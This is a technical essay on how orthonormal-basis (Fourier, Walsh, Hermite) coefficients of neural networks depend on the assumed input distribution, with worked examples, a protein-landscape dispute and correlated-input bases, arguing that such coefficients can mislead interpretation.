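# Why orthonormal-basis coefficients under the data distribution can mislead interpretation of networks

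## What the coefficients of a network are and how they are read

A trained neural network is a function that takes an input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of numbers, and returns an output, such as a score for one possible label. A standard way to study a complicated function is to write it as a weighted sum of simple ones. A Fourier series does this for a sound, using pure tones as the simple functions and weights that give the loudness of each tone. When the function is a network, the weights in this sum are the network's coefficients. People who work on interpretability (the study of what a trained network has learned and how it computes its answers) often treat a short list of the largest coefficients as a description of the network.

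The simple functions normally form an orthonormal basis, meaning roughly that no two of them overlap and that together they can build any function. Overlap is an average over inputs, so it depends on a chosen input distribution, which sets how heavily each input counts. This distribution usually stands in for the data the network receives in use, though it may not match that data well.

The mathematics is old, but its use on networks is more recent. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014) is a textbook treatment for functions of binary inputs. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) applies the same expansion to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) expand the part of a network between a chosen layer and an output, and use the coefficients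 to measure how much each group of neurons in that layer contributes. The best-known success is with networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). For example, *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found a handful of frequencies at every stage of the computation.

### Inner products, coefficients and energy

Write $\mu$ for the input distribution and $f$ for one output of the network. (A network with ten outputs has ten such functions, each with its own coefficients.) The inner product of two functions $f$ and $g$ under $\mu$ is the average of their product:

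$$\langle f,g\rangle_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)\,g(x)].$$

When two functions take only the values +1 and −1, their inner product equals the probability that they agree minus the probability that they disagree, as O'Donnell points out. An inner product of 0.8 therefore means they agree on 90% of inputs, and an inner product of 0 means they agree on half.

An orthonormal basis under $\mu$ is a family of functions $\varphi_0,\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ in which every member has mean square 1 and every pair has inner product 0, and which is large enough that weighted sums of its members can express any function of finite mean square. It is convenient to let $\varphi_0$ be the constant function 1. Now write the network as $f=\sum_i c_i\varphi_i$, multiply both sides by one basis function $\varphi_j$, and average over $\mu$. Every term on the right vanishes except the one with $i=j$, which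 leaves

$$c_j=\mathbb{E}_\mu[f\cdot\varphi_j].$$

The coefficient of $\varphi_j$ is the average of $f(x)\varphi_j(x)$ over inputs $x$ drawn from $\mu$, and the full list of coefficients is the spectrum of $f$. A coefficient is a kind of correlation, large when the network's output tends to agree with $\varphi_j$. Anyone can estimate it without looking inside the network by running the network on random inputs from $\mu$, multiplying each output by the value of $\varphi_j$ on that input, and taking the mean. If both factors are always ±1, ten thousand inputs give a standard error of at most 0.01.

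The squares of the coefficients obey a simple law, Parseval's identity. Expand both copies of $f$ and use orthonormality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^2]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_i c_i\varphi_i\sum_j c_j\varphi_j\Big]=\sum_{i,j}c_ic_j\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\varphi_i\varphi_j]$$
$$=\sum_i c_i^2.$$

The energy of $f$ is the sum of its squared coefficients. Since $\varphi_0=1$, the coefficient $c_0$ is the mean output, and subtracting $c_0^2$ from the energy gives the variance. The energy explained, or $R^2$, is the share of the variance that a chosen set of coefficients accounts for. It depends on the distribution, because both the variance and the coefficients do.

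### Parities, the basis for fair coin flips

Suppose the input is a string of $n$ bits, each coded as +1 or −1, and that $\mu$ makes them independent fair coin flips. For each subset $S$ of the inputs there is a parity function

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

which is +1 when an even number of the chosen bits are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The empty subset gives the constant 1. These are also the Walsh functions, which Episkoposian (2026), in *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century*, traces back to a construction that Walsh published in 1923.

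The parities $\chi_S$ are orthonormal because the bits are independent, fair ±1 coins. In the product $\chi_S\chi_T$, any bit that appears in both parities contributes $x_i^2=1$, so the product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. If $S$ and $T$ are the same, no bits remain and the average is 1. If they differ, at least one bit remains. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, because the bits are independent, and it equals 0 because each fair bit averages 0.

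There are $2^n$ parities, as many as there are possible inputs, so they form a basis for the real-valued functions on the $n$ bits. The degree of a parity is the number of bits in it. The degree of a function is the highest degree of any parity with a non-zero coefficient, which is also the definition in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. Degree matters in practice because the number of parities doubles with each added bit. Twenty bits have 1,048,576 parities, but only 211 of them have degree two or less.

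### A worked example: the AND of two bits

Let +1 stand for true, and let $f$ output 1 when both bits are true and 0 otherwise. The four possible inputs each have probability 1/4, and $f$ is zero on three of them. The coefficient of any parity is therefore 1/4 times the value of that parity at (+1, +1), which is 1. So all four coefficients equal 1/4:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2}{4}.$$

The expression $(1+x_1)/2$ is 1 when the first bit is true and 0 when it is false, and $(1+x_2)/2$ does the same for the second bit. Their product is the AND, and multiplying it out also gives the formula above. To show that every function on ±1 bits has such an expansion, O'Donnell builds one product of this kind for each input string, multiplies it by the function's value at that string, and adds the results.

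The energy is $4\times(1/4)^2=1/4$. This equals the probability that the AND is true, because an output of 0 or 1 equals its own square. Removing the constant term leaves a variance of 3/16. The two single-bit terms and the interaction term $x_1x_2$ each contribute a third of it.

Dropping the interaction leaves $(1+x_1+x_2)/4$, which gives 3/4 when both bits are true, 1/4 when one is, and −1/4 when neither is. This is off by 1/4 on every input, so the mean-square error is 1/16, the square of the missing coefficient. The energy explained is 2/3.

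The size of a coefficient depends on how one codes the output. O'Donnell usually codes true as −1 in both inputs and outputs, which makes the AND $\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_1x_2$. Its energy is 1 and one sign has flipped, but each non-constant term still has a third of the variance, so shares of variance are safer to compare than coefficients.

### Building a basis for many variables

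The parity basis is an instance of a general recipe. A single fair bit has the two-function basis $\{1,x\}$, and every parity is a product of one choice from that basis for each bit. The same thing works for any independent inputs. Take an orthonormal basis for each variable and form all the products. For two variables, the inner product of two such products splits:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi_a(x_1)\varphi_b(x_2)\cdot\varphi_{a'}(x_1)\varphi_{b'}(x_2)]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi_a(x_1)\varphi_{a'}(x_1)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\varphi_b(x_2)\varphi_{b'}(x_2)].$$

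The right side is 1 if the choices match in both variables and 0 otherwise. The split is valid only because $\mu$ is a product distribution, meaning that the variables are independent. O'Donnell proves the general statement in the same way.

The Gram–Schmidt procedure makes it easy to construct a one-variable basis. It takes any list of functions starting with the constant 1, subtracts from each function its overlap with the earlier ones, and rescales what is left to mean square 1. If the variable can take more than two values, the resulting basis depends on the choice of list.

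The number of coefficients needed to describe a function can depend on the choice of basis, as one of O'Donnell's examples shows. Two independent inputs each take the values a, b or c with equal probability, and $f$ is 1 when both are c and 0 otherwise. O'Donnell picks a one-variable basis whose first non-constant member separates a from the other two values and whose second separates b from c. In that basis $f$ has nine non-zero coefficients, the most it could have. If the basis is relabeled so that its first non-constant member separates c from a and b, $f$ has only four: 1/9, √2/9 twice, and 2/9. The energy is 1/9 in both bases. The energy that belongs to each set of variables does not depend on the basis either; for the first input alone, it is 2/81.

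### Hermite polynomials, the basis for Gaussian inputs

Many networks take real numbers rather than bits, and the usual mathematical stand-in for such inputs is a Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Running Gram–Schmidt on $1,z,z^2,z^3,\dots$ under that distribution yields the Hermite polynomials, of which the first four are

$$h_0=1,\quad h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

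The third function illustrates the procedure. The average of $z^2$ is 1, so $z^2$ overlaps with the constant function, and subtracting 1 removes the overlap. The average of $(z^2-1)^2$ is 2, so we divide by √2. For several independent Gaussian inputs, we multiply the single-input functions together, as before. The degree of a product is now the sum of its factors' degrees, so $h_2(z_1)$ and $h_1(z_1)h_1(z_2)$ both have degree two even though the first involves only one input.

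This basis is infinite. The expansion converges in mean square, meaning that the average squared error goes to zero as terms are added, but this does not guarantee that the error goes to zero at any particular input.

The rectified linear unit, a common building block of networks, returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. With Gaussian input its energy is 1/2, and its first four Hermite coefficients are about 0.399, 0.5, 0.282 and 0. The constant, linear and quadratic terms hold about 97.7% of the energy, and the linear and quadratic terms hold about 96.7% of the variance. By this measure the function is almost a parabola, even though it has a sharp corner at 0.

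### Why the reading attracts people

Once the distribution and the basis are fixed, the coefficients are unique, so two analysts who average over enough inputs will get the same numbers. Most ways of describing a network lack this property. The energies also add up without double counting, so a statement like "pairs of inputs account for 12% of the variance" has an exact meaning.

Truncation is also optimal. Suppose one may use only the basis functions in some set $K$, with any weights $a_i$. The error then has coefficients $c_i-a_i$ inside $K$ and $c_i$ outside it, so Parseval's identity gives

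$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(f-\sum_{i\in K}a_i\varphi_i\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_{i\in K}(c_i-a_i)^2+\sum_{i\notin K}c_i^2.$$

When a network is approximated with a subset of the basis functions, the best weights are the original coefficients, and the best subset of a given size is the one whose coefficients are largest in absolute value. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the omitted terms are the approximation error itself, not just an analogy for it.

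This guarantee is specific to mean-square error, for which keeping the $N$ largest coefficients involves no loss. Episkoposian compares keeping the $N$ largest Walsh coefficients with the best possible sum of $N$ Walsh functions under other measures of error. When the measure is the fourth root of the average fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the loss from keeping the largest coefficients can grow like $N^{1/4}$.

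The coefficients are useful for more than approximation. For example, O'Donnell expands the majority vote of three ±1 bits as $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$. There is no constant term, so the vote is unbiased. For a function with ±1 outputs, the probability that flipping a given bit changes the output is the sum of the squared coefficients of all parities containing that bit. For the first bit, this is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as expected, because a bit decides the vote exactly when the other two disagree.

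*ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for explaining language models, lists a set of such conversions. Two of them concern scores that game theorists devised for dividing credit among the members of a team. The Banzhaf score of an input is its single-input coefficient times −2 (the minus sign comes from how the bits are coded). The Shapley score also uses the coefficients of larger subsets that contain the input and have an odd number of inputs, each divided by the size of its subset. One spectrum can therefore replace several attribution methods, which is a practical reason to want it.

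### The reading as an argument

None of the mathematics so far says that a list of large coefficients describes what a network has learned. To get there takes an argument, which its users seldom write out in full. It has four premises:

1. The distribution $\mu$ is the relevant one for the question at hand, and it has an orthonormal basis that people can actually work with.
2. A few coefficients carry most of the energy.
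3. A function that reproduces the energy also reproduces the behaviour that matters.
4. The basis functions correspond to what the network computes.

The conclusion is that the few large coefficients describe what the network has learned.

Nobody can average over the true distribution of real data, so most applied work relies on an approximation to satisfy Premise 1. *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent* (2022), which tracks a network's coefficients across passes through the training data, uses the test dataset. This is reasonable if the test set resembles the inputs one cares about, but that resemblance is an assumption, and an orthonormal basis does not guarantee it. Zhao also notes that changing the distribution changes which functions are orthogonal, and can change which features count as low degree.

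Premise 2 is an empirical claim about networks. *SPEX* (2025), a Fourier method for explaining language models, relies on a version of it and adds that the large coefficients have low degree. Sparsity and low degree are separate properties. The parity of twenty bits has only one non-zero coefficient, but its degree is 20. The sum of a thousand bits has degree one, with its energy spread evenly over a thousand coefficients.

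If both of those premises hold, the truncation theorem above gives a short formula that is close to the network in mean square under $\mu$. Using this formula to infer the network's behaviour also requires premise 3, because the average error can be small while the error on some important group of inputs is large. Inferring the network's mechanism requires premise 4. The existence of a parity expansion is no evidence for that premise, because every function on $n$ bits has one, including functions that a machine computes without ever forming a parity. Zhao says explicitly that concentration of energy at low degree is a property of approximation and does not establish how a particular network represents anything.

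If all four premises held, a few large coefficients would be enough to understand a network. Suppose a network screens loan applications on twenty yes-or-no questions, and five coefficients account for 99% of the variance. A formula with five terms and a constant could then replace a table of more than a million rows, and an auditor could read it in a minute. If none of the five terms contained the question about marital status, every term that did would lie in the remaining 1%, and the auditor could conclude that the network makes no important use of marital status. An engineer could find the parts of the network that compute each of the five terms, remove the parts for one term, and predict which decisions would change. A second network with the same five coefficients would have learned the same thing in the same way, so nobody would need to audit it separately.

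## How the coefficients change with the assumed input distribution

The first premise requires a relevant input distribution μ with a usable basis. When the inputs are independent, the product construction supplies the basis, however uneven the probabilities are. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) applies this construction to features that take any finite number of values, each with some probability. It is harder to ensure that μ is relevant. The same network has a different spectrum under each distribution, and the spectra can differ enough to reverse the description of the network.

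### The product of two biased bits

Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where the two ±1 bits are independent and each has mean $m$. (A mean of 0.8 corresponds to a bit that is +1 90% of the time.) Each bit has variance $1-m^2$, so the rescaled bit

$$\varphi_i=\frac{x_i-m}{\sqrt{1-m^2}}$$

has mean 0 and mean square 1, and the four functions $1,\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\varphi_1\varphi_2$ form an orthonormal basis. Substituting $x_i=m+\sqrt{1-m^2}\,\varphi_i$ into $f$ gives

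$$f=m^2+m\sqrt{1-m^2}\,(\varphi_1+\varphi_2)+(1-m^2)\,\varphi_1\varphi_2.$$

At $m=0$ only the last term remains, and $f$ is a pure interaction. At $m=0.8$ the coefficients are 0.64, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. The single-variable terms then account for 0.4608 of the total variance of 0.5904, or 78%, and the interaction accounts for the other 22%. In general, the single-variable share is $2m^2/(1+m^2)$, which passes one half when $m$ is about 0.58.

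An analyst with fair-coin data would call this function a pure interaction, and an analyst with the biased data would call it mostly additive. Both would have computed correctly. When the bits are usually +1, the most common departure from the norm is a single −1, which flips the output whichever bit it is. An additive formula copes fairly well with that. Here the best one is $0.8(x_1+x_2)-0.64$:

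| Input | Probability at $m=0.8$ | Value of $f$ | Best additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.96 |
| one +1, one −1 | 0.18 | −1 | −0.64 |
| both −1 | 0.01 | 1 | −2.24 |

The formula is badly wrong in the last row, but that row has only 1% of the probability.

The function $(x_1-0.8)(x_2-0.8)$ shows the opposite pattern. It is a pure interaction when both means are 0.8, but under fair coins its single-bit terms hold 56% of the variance. We therefore can't assume that fair coins show a function as it really is and that bias distorts it.

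The same thing happens with real-valued inputs. The online tutorial *Hermite Polynomials and Applications in ML* shows that the basis for a Gaussian with mean $a$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ consists of the standard Hermite polynomials evaluated at $(x-a)/\sigma$. Let $f(x)=x^2$, let the variance be 1, and write $z=x-a$. Then

$$x^2=(a^2+1)+2a\,h_1(z)+\sqrt2\,h_2(z).$$

The variance is $4a^2+2$, of which the linear term contributes $4a^2$. The linear term's share is therefore zero at $a=0$, two thirds at $a=1$ and about 95% at $a=3$. A parabola is nearly straight over a short stretch far from its lowest point, so when the data come from such a stretch, the linear term accounts for nearly all of the variance.

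### What stays fixed

The values of $f$ do not depend on μ. If the bits are independent and each takes both values with non-zero probability, then for any means, at least one coefficient involving a given bit is non-zero exactly when the network's output depends on that bit. The highest degree also stays the same. Each $x_i$ is a constant plus a multiple of $\varphi_i$, so changing the means can create terms of lower degree but never of higher degree.

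The sizes of the coefficients, however, can change with the assumed distribution. People use these sizes to judge which terms are important, at which degrees the energy lies, and whether a few terms are enough. Whether the spectrum is sparse depends on the distribution as well as the function. For example, the parity of twenty independent ±1 bits has a single non-zero coefficient when the bits are fair coin flips. If every bit has mean 0.8 instead, all 1,048,576 coefficients are non-zero, most of the energy lies around degree seven, and no single coefficient holds more than about 0.013% of it.

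Explanations of individual decisions inherit this dependence. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives each feature a Shapley score by comparing the average output when some features keep their actual values and the others vary according to μ. Morales proves that each term of the expansion, evaluated at the input in question, is split equally among the features in that term. (Terms of even size count here, unlike in the formula from *ProxySPEX*, because the starting point is the average output and not a fully masked input.)

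We can apply this to $x_1x_2$ at the input (+1, −1), where the output is −1. Under fair coins, the average output is 0 and each bit receives −0.5. At $m=0.8$, the average output is 0.64, the first bit receives −0.02, and the second receives −1.62. The second bit, whose value is unusual at this $m$, now accounts for nearly all of the difference from the average. This sensibly explains why the output differs from a typical one, and what is typical depends on μ.

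Morales also bounds how far SHAP values can move when an analyst drops terms from the expansion. The bound is the size of the dropped part times a weight that grows with the basis functions' values at the input being explained. Morales says high-order terms usually have a negligible effect on attributions. I expect this to fail for rare inputs, where the basis functions are large. In the two-bit example, dropping the interaction moves each score by 0.02 at (+1, +1) but by 1.62 at (−1, −1).

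### Learning under randomly biased inputs

Bias in the inputs can also make a function easier to learn. Suppose a target function depends on only $k$ of $d$ input bits, and a network must learn which. If the target is a parity and the bits are independent and unbiased, the target has zero correlation with each bit, so early training gets almost no signal about which bits matter. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows like $d^{k-1}$. If the bits instead have means $m_i$, the coefficient of bit $j$ in the same parity is $\sqrt{1-m_j^2}$ times the product of the means of the other $k-1$ bits in the parity, which is zero only if one of those means is zero.

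Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, turn this into a general result. They draw each bit's mean at random between $-\eta$ and $\eta$, where $\eta$ is at most 3/4. For every relevant bit $j$ of any target that depends on $k$ bits, they prove that

$$\Pr\big(|c_j|<\varepsilon\,\eta^{k-1}\sqrt{\mathrm{Inf}_j}\big)\le O(\varepsilon^{1/k}),$$

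where $c_j$ is the single-bit coefficient under the biased distribution and $\mathrm{Inf}_j$ is the sum of the squared fair-coin coefficients of all parities containing bit $j$. The proof uses the fact that a polynomial in random means is rarely close to zero unless it is zero everywhere. With high probability, then, every relevant bit has a visible coefficient of its own. Cornacchia and colleagues go on to show that a two-layer network can learn any such target from about $d^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

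The theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The number of relevant bits, $k$, must stay bounded as $d$ grows, because the guaranteed signal shrinks like $\eta^{k-1}$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $k=20$, that factor is about two in a million. The training procedure is also simplified, updating the first layer once and then training only the second. Finally, the means must be random, because for any fixed choice of means, some targets still need more than $d^2$ examples. These include products of the rescaled bits, similar in form to the two-bit product $(x_1-0.8)(x_2-0.8)$.

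An experiment with ordinary training points the same way. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on

$$x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6,$$

hiding these six bits among 50. With fair coins the error fell quickly at first, as the network picked up $x_1$, and then stalled. The plateaus gradually disappeared as $\eta$ rose to 0.5. Training time also grew more slowly with the number of input bits when the bias was larger.

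For Gaussian inputs, the corresponding target depends on a single projection $w\cdot x$. Let $r$ be the degree of the lowest non-constant Hermite term with a non-zero coefficient. When $r$ is at least two, one common training method needs about $d^{r-1}$ examples. Adding a random shift to the inputs almost always creates a linear term, as the shift did for $x^2$. Cornacchia and colleagues give an algorithm that uses shifted inputs for its first step and then recovers $w$ from about $d\ln^2 d$ examples. It succeeds with probability just under one half, because the starting guess must lie on the correct side of the sphere. The guarantee covers functions with bounded slope and some curvature.

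These results concern learning a target, but they also bear on interpreting a trained network. A network that learned the six-bit function from biased data would have sizeable single-bit coefficients under that data. Those coefficients would not show that it had learned a simpler function, since the target is the same one on which training stalls when the bits are fair coin flips.

### The dispute over protein landscapes

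Biologists have argued over a closely related problem, and both sides have used real data. A protein sequence landscape assigns a measured property, such as how strongly an antibody binds to a virus, to each variant of a protein. The inputs are the amino acids at a few chosen sites, and biologists call the interactions among them epistasis. The amount of epistasis in a landscape depends on the reference point used to measure it.

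The coefficients of a protein landscape can be defined relative to a reference sequence, usually the natural or "wild-type" protein, or by averaging over all variants. With a reference, the coefficient of a mutation is its effect on that one sequence, and the coefficient of a pair is whatever the double mutant adds beyond the two single effects. If each site has two possible states, averaging gives the parity expansion under a uniform distribution. Both are cases of an expansion in products of $(x_i-p)$, where $x_i$ is 0 for the reference state and 1 for the mutant, and $p$ is the probability of a mutation. Setting $p=1/2$ gives the averaged coefficients, up to a factor of two per site. Setting $p=0$ gives the reference-based ones and puts all the weight on the reference sequence. The variance is then zero, so there is no orthonormal basis and no energy to divide among the coefficients.

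*The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) argues for averaging the effects of mutations over variants instead of measuring them from a single reference variant. Its toy landscape is again the AND function, with two sites, two states per site, and a value of 1 for only one of the four variants. The single-mutation effects account for none, a third or two thirds of the variance, measured as a squared correlation, depending on which variant is the reference. The averaged effects account for two thirds and don't require choosing a reference.

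They then reanalysed 20 experimental datasets, each with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants. Averaged single-site effects and pairwise interactions explained a median of 96% of the variance in held-out data, and at least 92% in every dataset. When they computed reference-based terms directly from the measurements and used them to predict variants with more mutations, the terms explained a median of less than 20% of the variance, even with three-way interactions included. They conclude that proteins are simple and that the choice of a reference had made them look complicated.

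Part of that simplicity comes instead from an S-shaped curve. Park and colleagues pass the sum of the effects through it to allow for upper and lower limits on what an experiment can measure. The curve raised the median for single-site effects from 59% to 92%. In one antibody dataset, where 99.9% of variants were at the lower limit, it raised the figure from 1% to 97%.

*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) replied in January to a preprint that Park and colleagues had posted in September 2023, a year before the journal version. Phillips and Desai had worked on several of the original datasets. The reply mainly argues that both sides had fitted the same landscape. Most of the original studies estimated reference-based coefficients by least squares, using all the variants at once. For two-state sites, a least-squares model with terms up to a given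 order makes identical predictions in either form, and a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. Dupic and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated landscape with 12 sites and on one of the antibody datasets. They attribute the poor result for reference-based analysis to computing each term by subtracting a few noisy measurements, which they say researchers seldom do.

Dupic and colleagues also argue that explained variance does not determine which interactions are important. In the antibody dataset, cross-validation favoured a model with five-way interactions. Some five-way coefficients reached 0.5, with an estimated error of about 0.005, but added little to the explained variance. An antibody evolves by single mutations from a particular starting sequence, and an interaction can block one of those steps even if it matters little across all 65,536 variants. They add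 that the averaged coefficients still depend on a reference, because they all change if an experimenter adds a site or holds one fixed.

The journal version contains a counterargument about regression, using the toy landscape. When the reference is the value-0 variant opposite the active one, neither single mutation has any effect, but a regression on single-site terms gives both an effect and attributes 67% of the variance to them. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that regression misstates the reference-based coefficients. Dupic and colleagues accept that such estimates are often biased and less accurate than the averaged ones, but reply that the effects on a particular protein are physical quantities, and that difficulty in estimating them is not a reason to ask about other quantities instead.

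The equivalence result seems to settle the question of prediction, because a pairwise model that fits well across all variants fits equally well in either set of coefficients. The gap between 96% and under 20% therefore reflects the method of estimation more than the choice of reference. The two groups still disagree about which sequences should count. Park and colleagues want rules for the whole space of variants, but they grant that a reference is appropriate for studying a few mutations in one particular protein. Dupic and colleagues grant that averages suit populations in which genes recombine freely. Each group's coefficients must be converted before they can be used to answer the other's question.

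### Is it enough to state the distribution?

The coefficients depend on μ just as any average depends on its population, but this does not make them useless. If analysts state μ and choose it to match their question, the coefficients give an exact answer. Someone who wants to predict $x_1x_2$ on data with $m=0.8$ benefits from knowing that the single-bit terms account for 78% of the variance. A full spectrum also loses no information, since the substitution that produced the biased coefficients can convert them to any other set of means.

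People keep only the large coefficients, which are not enough to calculate the coefficients under another input distribution. For example, the additive formula that explains 78% of the variance at $m=0.8$ has a mean-square error of 0.13 there but 2.69 on fair coins. The variance of $f$ on fair coins is 1, so the formula does far worse than a constant guess of 0.

If no input is more than $R$ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the mean-square error can grow by at most a factor of $R$. In the two-bit example $R$ is 25, because the probability of the input (−1, −1) rises from 0.01 to 0.25. This bound is useful when two populations differ only slightly, and in that case the reply holds up well. But $R$ multiplies across independent inputs. For twenty bits that go from a mean of 0.8 to fair coins, it is $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, which is too large for the bound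 to be useful.

Some questions also have no single matching distribution. Suppose a bank's loan network multiplies two yes-or-no answers. In one region, 90% of applicants answer yes to each question, while in another only half do. An auditor using data from the first region would report a mostly additive rule, and one using data from the second would report an interaction. Pooling the data would produce a third description that fits neither region. No choice of μ is right for an auditor who wants to know how the network combines the answers, because the network performs the same multiplication in both regions.

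Coefficients computed under a stated input distribution can describe a network's average behaviour on that population, but they give little support to claims about what the network has learned in general. An analyst can make such general claims safer by computing the coefficients under several plausible distributions and keeping only the conclusions that hold in all of them. However, each distribution needs a usable orthonormal basis, and multiplying together basis functions of the individual inputs provides one only when the inputs are independent.

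## Correlated inputs and the loss of an orthogonal basis

Real inputs are seldom independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and each word in a sentence limits which words can plausibly follow. Some dependence comes from how people prepare data. A network often receives a category, such as the colour of a car, as a one-hot code, a row of bits with one bit for each possible value. Exactly one bit is on, so if the bit for red is on, all the others are off.

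If two fair ±1 bits agree 95% of the time, then $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2]=0.9$. The four parities $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ can still express every function of the two bits, but they are no longer orthogonal. The inner product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.9, as is that of $x_1x_2$ and the constant 1.

Suppose a network outputs $f=x_1$. An analyst who averages $f$ against each parity, as one would for independent fair coins, gets 1 for $x_1$, 0.9 for $x_2$ and 0 for the other two. The squares of these averages add up to 1.81, but the energy of $f$ is 1. Parseval's identity fails because the averages count twice whatever the two bits share. The second bit looks almost as important as the first, even though the network ignores it.

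### Gram–Schmidt and the choice of order

The Gram–Schmidt procedure removes the overlap, but someone has to decide which function comes first. If $x_1$ does, the procedure keeps it and replaces $x_2$ with what remains after subtracting the overlap:

$$u_1=x_1,\qquad u_2=\frac{x_2-0.9\,x_1}{\sqrt{0.19}}.$$

The coefficients of $f=x_1$ are then (1, 0). If $x_2$ comes first, the two functions are $x_2$ and $(x_1-0.9\,x_2)/\sqrt{0.19}$, and the coefficients of $f$ are (0.9, 0.436). Both bases are orthonormal, and the squared coefficients add up to 1 in both. However, neither the network nor the data determines which order to use, and the choice changes the share of the variance assigned to $x_2$ from 0% when $x_1$ comes first to 81% when $x_2$ does.

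One compromise is to average over all the orders, which gives the Shapley effects. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) describes these as a way to divide the shared contributions of correlated inputs fairly. Here the first bit gets 59.5% of the variance and the second gets 40.5%. The shares add up to 100% again, but the second bit gets its share even though the network ignores it.

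For longer strings of bits, Zhang (2019), in *Intelligible Models for Learning Categorical Data via Generalized Fourier Spectrum*, gives an explicit orthonormal basis. It treats the data as if they arrived one bit at a time, each with a probability that depends on the earlier bits. The function for bit $i$ is

$$\varphi_i(x)=x_i\sqrt{\frac{p(-x_i\mid\text{earlier bits})}{p(x_i\mid\text{earlier bits})}},$$

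and the function for a larger subset is the product of the functions for its members. The square root is small when the earlier bits make the value of $x_i$ likely, and large when that value is a surprise. For the two correlated bits, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are exactly the $u_1$ and $u_2$ above.

Zhang computes the coefficients for the majority vote of three bits in a chain, where the first bit is a fair coin and each later bit copies the one before it but flips with some probability. If that probability is 0.1 and the basis is built starting from the first bit, the single-bit coefficients are 0.82, 0.54 and 0.06, and the three-bit coefficient is −0.18. The vote treats the three bits alike, yet the first bit's coefficient accounts for 67% of the variance and the third's for 0.4%. The chain has the same distribution in reverse, so an analyst who built the basis starting from the third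 bit would get the same numbers with the first and third bits swapped.

Zhang proves that dependent bits have no orthonormal basis in which each function involves only the bits in its own subset and the function for a larger subset is the product of single-bit functions. In such a basis, each single-bit function would have mean 0 and mean square 1, so it would have to be the standardized bit, up to sign. Orthogonality to the constant function would then require every product of different standardized bits to average 0, which happens only if the bits are independent. Zhang's basis has the product property, but its functions can involve bits outside their subsets. For example, the function for $x_2$ also involves $x_1$, so its coefficient concerns the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ does not predict.

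### A one-variable rule with eight equal coefficients

Reing and colleagues encountered this problem inside networks with their method, Activation Spectroscopy, which codes each neuron in a layer as a ±1 bit. Real data produce only some of the possible bit patterns, and feeding the network random patterns would reveal little about how it normally operates. They therefore keep the ordinary parities and the fair-coin average, but set the function to 0 on every pattern that does not occur in the data. This gives a valid orthonormal expansion of the modified function, which differs from the network's original function.

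They illustrate a difficulty with five variables, of whose 32 possible patterns only four occur:

| Pattern | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| third | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| fourth | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| the other 28 | | | | | | 0 |

In the four rows that occur, $f$ equals $x_3$, so its simplest description uses one variable. Each coefficient is 1/32 times the sum of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over those rows. A parity that matches $f$ in all four rows has coefficient 4/32, or 1/8. Every other parity matches in two rows and fails in two, so its coefficient is 0. The eight matching parities are $x_3$, $x_4$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and each of these multiplied by $x_5$. The five-way parity therefore has the same coefficient as $x_3$, and terms of degree one account for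 only a quarter of the energy.

Setting the function to 0 elsewhere amounts to multiplying $x_3$ by a function that is 1 on the four rows and 0 on the rest:

$$x_3\cdot\frac{1+x_1x_2x_3}{2}\cdot\frac{1+x_3x_4}{2}\cdot\frac{1+x_5}{2}.$$

Multiplying this out yields the eight terms. The three fractions encode facts about the data, namely that $x_3=x_1x_2$, that $x_4=x_3$, and that $x_5$ is always 1. The high-degree terms come from those facts and not from the rule. (Reing and colleagues explain the five-way term by saying that $x_1x_2x_4x_5$ equals $x_3$ on these rows. In fact that product is always 1 there, which is why multiplying $x_3$ by it changes nothing.)

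Their remedy is to add a redundancy filter to the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard search for large coefficients. The algorithm builds subsets one variable at a time. At each step it uses random samples to estimate the total squared coefficient of all subsets that extend the current choice, and it abandons the branch if the total is too small. The filter also rejects a new variable if, on the data, it overlaps with any parity of the variables already in the subset. There are exponentially many such parities, but the same sampling method can estimate the sum of all the squared overlaps at once. The running time grows only by a constant factor.

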